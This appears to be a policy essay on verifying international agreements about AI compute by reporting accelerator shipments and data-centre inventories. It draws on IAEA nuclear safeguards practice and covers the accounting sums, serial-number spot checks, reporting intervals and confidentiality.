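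Deciding who files is harder than it was for nuclear equipment. Nvidia sells some accelerators directly to data centres and others through server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. It also sells through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under US rules, Nvidia is not responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the goods. Each company that transfers accelerators to another should therefore report that transfer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests something similar, with reports from producers, sellers and resellers.

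As in the nuclear system, companies could report to a national authority, which would forward the information. The authority would have to handle far more companies, but finding them should be easier than finding a university's fuel-cycle research. Every reseller would appear as a buyer in its supplier's report, so the authority could trace the chips from each supplier to the next buyer.

| Field | Nuclear precedent | Purpose |
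|---|---|---|
| Model and number | Identity and quantity of each export | Shows how much computing power has moved |
| Serial numbers | The IAEA's guidelines suggest them for equipment | Tell apart accelerators of the same model |
| Seller, buyer and delivery address | Location of intended use | Show who holds the goods next, even if the final user is unknown |
| Dates of dispatch and delivery | Date of export only | Separate goods on their way from goods that are missing |
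| A reference number that both parties use | Batch names in reports on nuclear material | Lets software pair the two reports |

The IAEA's experience shows why the reference number matters. In 2016 the agency was receiving reports of about 900,000 transactions in nuclear material a year, about 500,000 of them transfers. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agency's software could automatically pair the shipper's and receiver's reports for about 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of foreign ones. Some of the unmatched transfers stayed open for years. The paper recommends that the receiver repeat the shipper's batch name and quantities and send corrections afterwards. Under the same rule, a data centre that found 990 accelerators in a consignment of 1,000 would report 1,000 and then correct the figure by ten.

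Some reports of transfers had no matching report from the other side because nuclear-weapon states report voluntarily. An agreement on accelerator chips would have the same problem if only some countries joined.

Both forms also have to use the same unit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) distinguishes the chip, the circuit board that carries it and the server that encloses several boards. If sellers reported 1,000 servers and data centres reported 8,000 chips, the figures would agree only if the servers held eight chips each. The packaged chip seems the best unit, because it remains one item when someone moves it to another server.

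A supplier of graphite can stay below the minimum quantities in the nuclear rules by splitting its orders, and a seller of accelerators could do the same if chip reporting had a similar limit. Reporting every sale of a listed model between businesses would be safer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a low threshold for registering data-centre chips because a register would cost little to run and would make it easier to supervise those chips later if they proved dangerous. The online proposal *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* adds that it is easier to take chips off a register than to trace unregistered ones. The main objection is privacy. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting any tracking to the types or quantities of chips that raise fewer concerns about individuals, which would exempt a student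 who buys a single card.

A quarterly interval is reasonable, although the nuclear record contains no technical reason for it. Chip factories are used to it because US rules already require them to report quarterly on some of their customers. The 60 days allowed for filing after each quarter are harder to justify if companies file directly on a shared website. A 15-day deadline would cut the longest reporting lag from 151 days to 106.

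### The inventory declaration

Everyone should count their inventory on the same day, the last day of a shipment quarter. Otherwise, shipments made between the count and the end of the quarter will distort the comparison between inventories and shipments. The Additional Protocol lets each state choose the date of its initial declaration. That does little harm when nobody intends to balance the figures, but it would not work here because inventories have to be checked against shipments.

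The first count would be the hardest. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives states 120 days to find and register their clusters, less than the 180 days the Additional Protocol allows for a mostly descriptive declaration. Aarne and Petrie expect a "census" based partly on chipmakers' own records, which leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. Some of these might turn up later as an unexplained surplus, which IAEA accounting calls "accidental gain".

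The operator of the building should file the declaration, even for machines that belong to a tenant. If owners filed as well, the same accelerators would appear twice. The Additional Protocol supports this choice, because a nuclear site's declaration covers every building on the site, whoever owns it. Warehouses, repair shops and server factories would also have to file, since they hold accelerators.

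For each site, the declaration would record the accelerators' models, quantities and serial numbers, and whether they are in use, in storage or broken. Under the draft treaty, it would also describe how they are connected, which helps show whether they could work together on one large training run.

The Additional Protocol offers no model for most of a data-centre inventory declaration, because governments dropped the idea of an equipment inventory in 1992. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export records show how many accelerators a buyer has received over time, not how many it has now, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

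The best threshold depends partly on what outsiders can see. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how easy data centres of different sizes are to find, assuming nobody is trying to hide them.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the other two rows |
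| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

The data-centre counts are 2023 estimates and include many sites without accelerators. The evidence that satellites can find the larger sites comes from one classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than this classifier.

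Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the international body would depend mainly on paperwork, and shipment reports would be its best clue to undeclared sites. But if sellers report every accelerator and only large sites declare their stock, the two sets of figures will never match. One solution is to adapt the nuclear rule for impure uranium. Each country would list every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents separately and report a national total for the rest.

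### Balancing the two

The next step is to compare the two declarations, as the IAEA does with stocks and flows of nuclear material. In the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the term for any difference is "material unaccounted for". For accelerators, the sum is:

**opening inventory + imports + domestic deliveries − exports − retirements = closing inventory**

"Domestic deliveries" has to cover only accelerators that a domestic manufacturer is supplying for the first time. If it included resales, an imported accelerator that a distributor passed on to a data centre would count twice, once as an import and once as a domestic delivery.

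Here is the calculation for a country in 2027, with invented figures.

| Line | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory of data centres | 200,000 |
| Imports and domestic deliveries | +60,000 |
| Exports | −5,000 |
| Retirements | −8,000 |
| Expected closing inventory | 247,000 |
| Declared closing inventory | 231,000 |
| Gap | 16,000 |

The gap of 16,000 does not necessarily mean smuggling. Suppose sellers shipped 18,000 of the 60,000 chips in the last quarter, and those chips were still in lorries, warehouses and server factories on 31 December. They count as deliveries, but no data centre has them yet.

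That exceeds the gap by 2,000 accelerators, and the excess also needs an explanation. Most likely, another 2,000 were in transit when the year began, so the opening inventory left them out and the closing one included them. An extra line for accelerators "in transit or stored" at the start and end of the year would show whether this is right.

| | In data centres | In transit or stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
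| Opening inventory | 200,000 | 2,000 | 202,000 |
| Net change over the year | | | +47,000 |
| Expected closing inventory | | | 249,000 |
| Declared closing inventory | 231,000 | 18,000 | 249,000 |

The new line needs to include the warehouse's address so that an inspector can go there and count. Without it, an owner who had installed all 18,000 and secretly sold 16,000 older machines could use the late shipments to explain the missing machines.

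Accounting for accelerators is in one respect easier than accounting for uranium. A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid can never measure it exactly, so the IAEA has to judge whether a shortfall is larger than the expected measurement error. Inspectors can count accelerators one by one, as they do fuel assemblies at a reactor. Any gap between declared shipments and inventories that goods in transit don't explain comes from a mistake, a loss or a false declaration.

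### What the sum would catch

A dishonest owner could balance the account by declaring 247,000 accelerators while holding 231,000, and only an inspection would reveal the shortage.

With serial numbers, such an inspection takes fairly little work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a method in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and the operator must produce the matching chips. If 16,000 of the 247,000 chips were missing, a sample of 45 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, the inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

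Inspectors must also check that the machines are real. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and, for stronger proof, verifying a chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key.

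Comparing shipment declarations with data-centre inventories works best when chips disappear between the seller and the data centre. If a distributor reports sending 500 accelerators to a reseller, and nobody later declares holding them or selling them on, the international body knows whom to ask. To escape notice, smugglers would need the distributor to leave the sale out of its report, or a data centre to declare accelerators it never received.

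### Annual, quarterly or continuous

The intervals between declarations affect how soon a loss is discovered. Suppose some accelerators disappear from a data centre on 1 February 2027, and the operator reports its stock truthfully but only when a declaration is due. The first two arrangements in the table use the IAEA's deadlines. The third assumes that operators confirm their lists within a week of the end of each month.

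| Arrangement | Loss appears by | Days after the loss | Inventories a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly shipments, annual inventories | 15 May 2028 | 469 | 1 |
| Quarterly for both | 30 May 2027 | 118 | 4 |
| Continuous register by serial number | 7 March 2027 | 34 | 12 confirmations |

Declaring shipments quarterly and inventories annually copies the Additional Protocol and places the smallest burden on data centres, but the stock of chips changes too fast for this schedule. If the country in the example kept receiving 60,000 accelerators a year, about 22,000 more would arrive between the count on 31 December and the deadline on 15 May, which is more than the gap the inventory was supposed to explain.

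Chip shipments and data-centre inventories could both be declared quarterly. Data centres are much easier to survey every quarter than the universities, mines and factories in a nuclear declaration, because their operators need records of their machines anyway. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet already tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

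The total burden depends on the threshold. The US government estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds in its 2024 proposal for quarterly reports, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). If every data centre with the power for 10,000 H100s had to file each quarter, the world total would be at most about 5,300 inventories a year. With a threshold of 100 H100s, the total could reach 120,000. Even 120,000 is well below the number of transactions that states report to the IAEA, although each inventory would contain many more items.

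A continuous register keeps a separate record for each accelerator and updates it whenever the accelerator changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register, running from manufacture to destruction, with nuclear material accountancy, and describes it as feasible in the near term. A closer nuclear precedent is "near real time accountancy", in which a plant keeps a detailed record of each item and makes it available to the IAEA almost immediately. The IAEA's glossary associates this method mainly with plants that process large amounts of material, where waiting for the annual stocktaking would be too slow.

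A register would also allow surprise checks without a visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which the US government picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send in the chip, for example to a nearby embassy. But the register depends on reports, so if nobody reports a theft, it will show the chip at its old location until someone has to confirm that it is still there.

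Quarterly reporting of both chip shipments and data-centre inventories seems the best place to start, with an annual total for small holdings. It would reveal the loss in the example almost a year sooner than reporting at the Additional Protocol's intervals, and the largest operators could probably produce most of the figures from existing records. If both forms include serial numbers from the beginning, the international body can later turn them into a register without another census.

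### Commercial and military secrets

Shipment reports would reveal who is buying from whom, and inventories would reveal how much computing power each company has. Companies would want assurances that neither would reach their competitors.

Committee 24 dealt with the same worry about confidentiality. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Japan wanted detailed protection and pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on confidentiality. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and Korea proposed an independent commission to supervise the inspectors. The final text requires a "stringent regime", which the Board approves and periodically reviews, but leaves the details outside the protocol so that they can change. In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which the IAEA had broken its earlier duty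 to protect such information.

That record is encouraging, but the commercial stakes are probably higher for accelerators. A list of Nvidia's customers with quarterly quantities would be far more valuable to a competitor than the address of a company that buys control rods. The forms can leave out prices, which aren't needed to find a chip. Separate forms also allow access to be limited, so that staff who match up sales need not see a data centre's full inventory.

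Governments may worry more about declaring the addresses of data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that accelerators are easier to monitor, and to disable if necessary, when they are concentrated in declared places. But a government that expects a war could see a list of those places as a set of targets.

There is also a political objection. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* presents the argument of ITI, a technology industry association, that compulsory tracking of exported chips would suggest growing US government control over American AI technology and push foreign customers towards other suppliers. The argument concerns chip tracking rather than written declarations, but a register in Washington would arouse similar suspicion. A register held by an international body would arouse less, provided that the United States also declared its own stock.

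### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

**Accelerators are mass-produced and soon replaced.** A reactor vessel can stay in place for decades, while Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years. Retirements therefore make up a large part of the account, and they are easy to falsify. Few are due to faults. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at a US computing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, faults would account for about 900 of the 8,000 retirements in the invented example. The rest would mostly be unwanted but working machines, which smugglers might still be able to sell. The draft treaty sensibly counts every retired chip as working until the agency has certified its destruction.

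Rapid replacement also helps, because after several years of complete shipment reports most of the accelerators in use would have a record, even if the first census had been poor. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. That is a strong argument for finding the old chips if a treaty is meant to prevent any secret project, but it matters less if the aim is to measure smuggling.

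**Many accelerators never cross a border.** If China makes accelerators and installs them at home, a report on exports alone would omit them. The shipment report therefore has to include domestic deliveries, a requirement that governments have never accepted for nuclear equipment.

**Third countries assemble the servers.** Suppose 8,000 accelerators go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico in November and on to Brazil in January. Taiwan and Mexico each report an export of 8,000, so the same accelerators add 16,000 to the total for world exports. Serial numbers reveal the double counting. At the end of the year, the accelerators are still in Mexico, where they will never be used, and the line for goods in transit or stored covers them.

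Customers can rent computing power. This has no parallel with uranium or centrifuges, because a country that wants plutonium for a weapon needs the material itself. An agreement meant to track users would need a third declaration, listing large customers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) discuss a simple register in which operators record which models and projects their chips are working on, but they think an operator could probably falsify it.

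A fixed performance threshold becomes less effective over time. Chipmakers can design around it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 to get round US controls on exports to China. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a given task requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If so, in two years about 1,100 accelerators could do what takes 10,000 today, and in three years about 370 could. Sites now large enough for satellites to spot would shrink until they looked like ordinary buildings.

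The list in Annex II can be changed in theory, but nobody does it. The draft treaty instead lets the head of the new agency's technical body lower the size limit for clusters immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approves it, and any council member can block it. Recording chip models and quantities, instead of only total computing power, would also help because the technical body could then apply a new threshold to old reports without asking everyone to file again.

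### One declaration or two

There is a good case for combining the two declarations. Each data centre would send one form every quarter listing its opening stock, receipts, transfers, retirements and closing stock, much like the account a nuclear plant keeps for its uranium. The shipment and inventory dates would always agree, companies would have one deadline, and the software would have to reconcile fewer mismatched reports. The US programme for approved data centres already works partly this way.

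The weakness of a data-centre inventory is that all its figures come from the same company. A data centre that had sold 16,000 accelerators to smugglers could report receiving 16,000 fewer, and its form would still be consistent. If suppliers reported their shipments separately, they would have to lie too, and they may have no reason to. Export reports on nuclear equipment are valuable for the same reason.

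Having two separate declarations also helps when one side stops cooperating, as the continuing duty to report exports to Iran shows. If a country left an agreement on accelerators, foreign sellers could keep reporting their deliveries, and other governments would have a rough idea of how fast its stock was growing. They would know much less about a country that made its own accelerators.

The most important requirement is that the seller and the holder report independently, whether on one form or two. They could use the same website, serial numbers and quarterly dates, which would provide most of the convenience of a combined declaration. A data centre could start from a list of the deliveries its suppliers had reported, as long as it had to confirm each one and could not change the supplier's entry.
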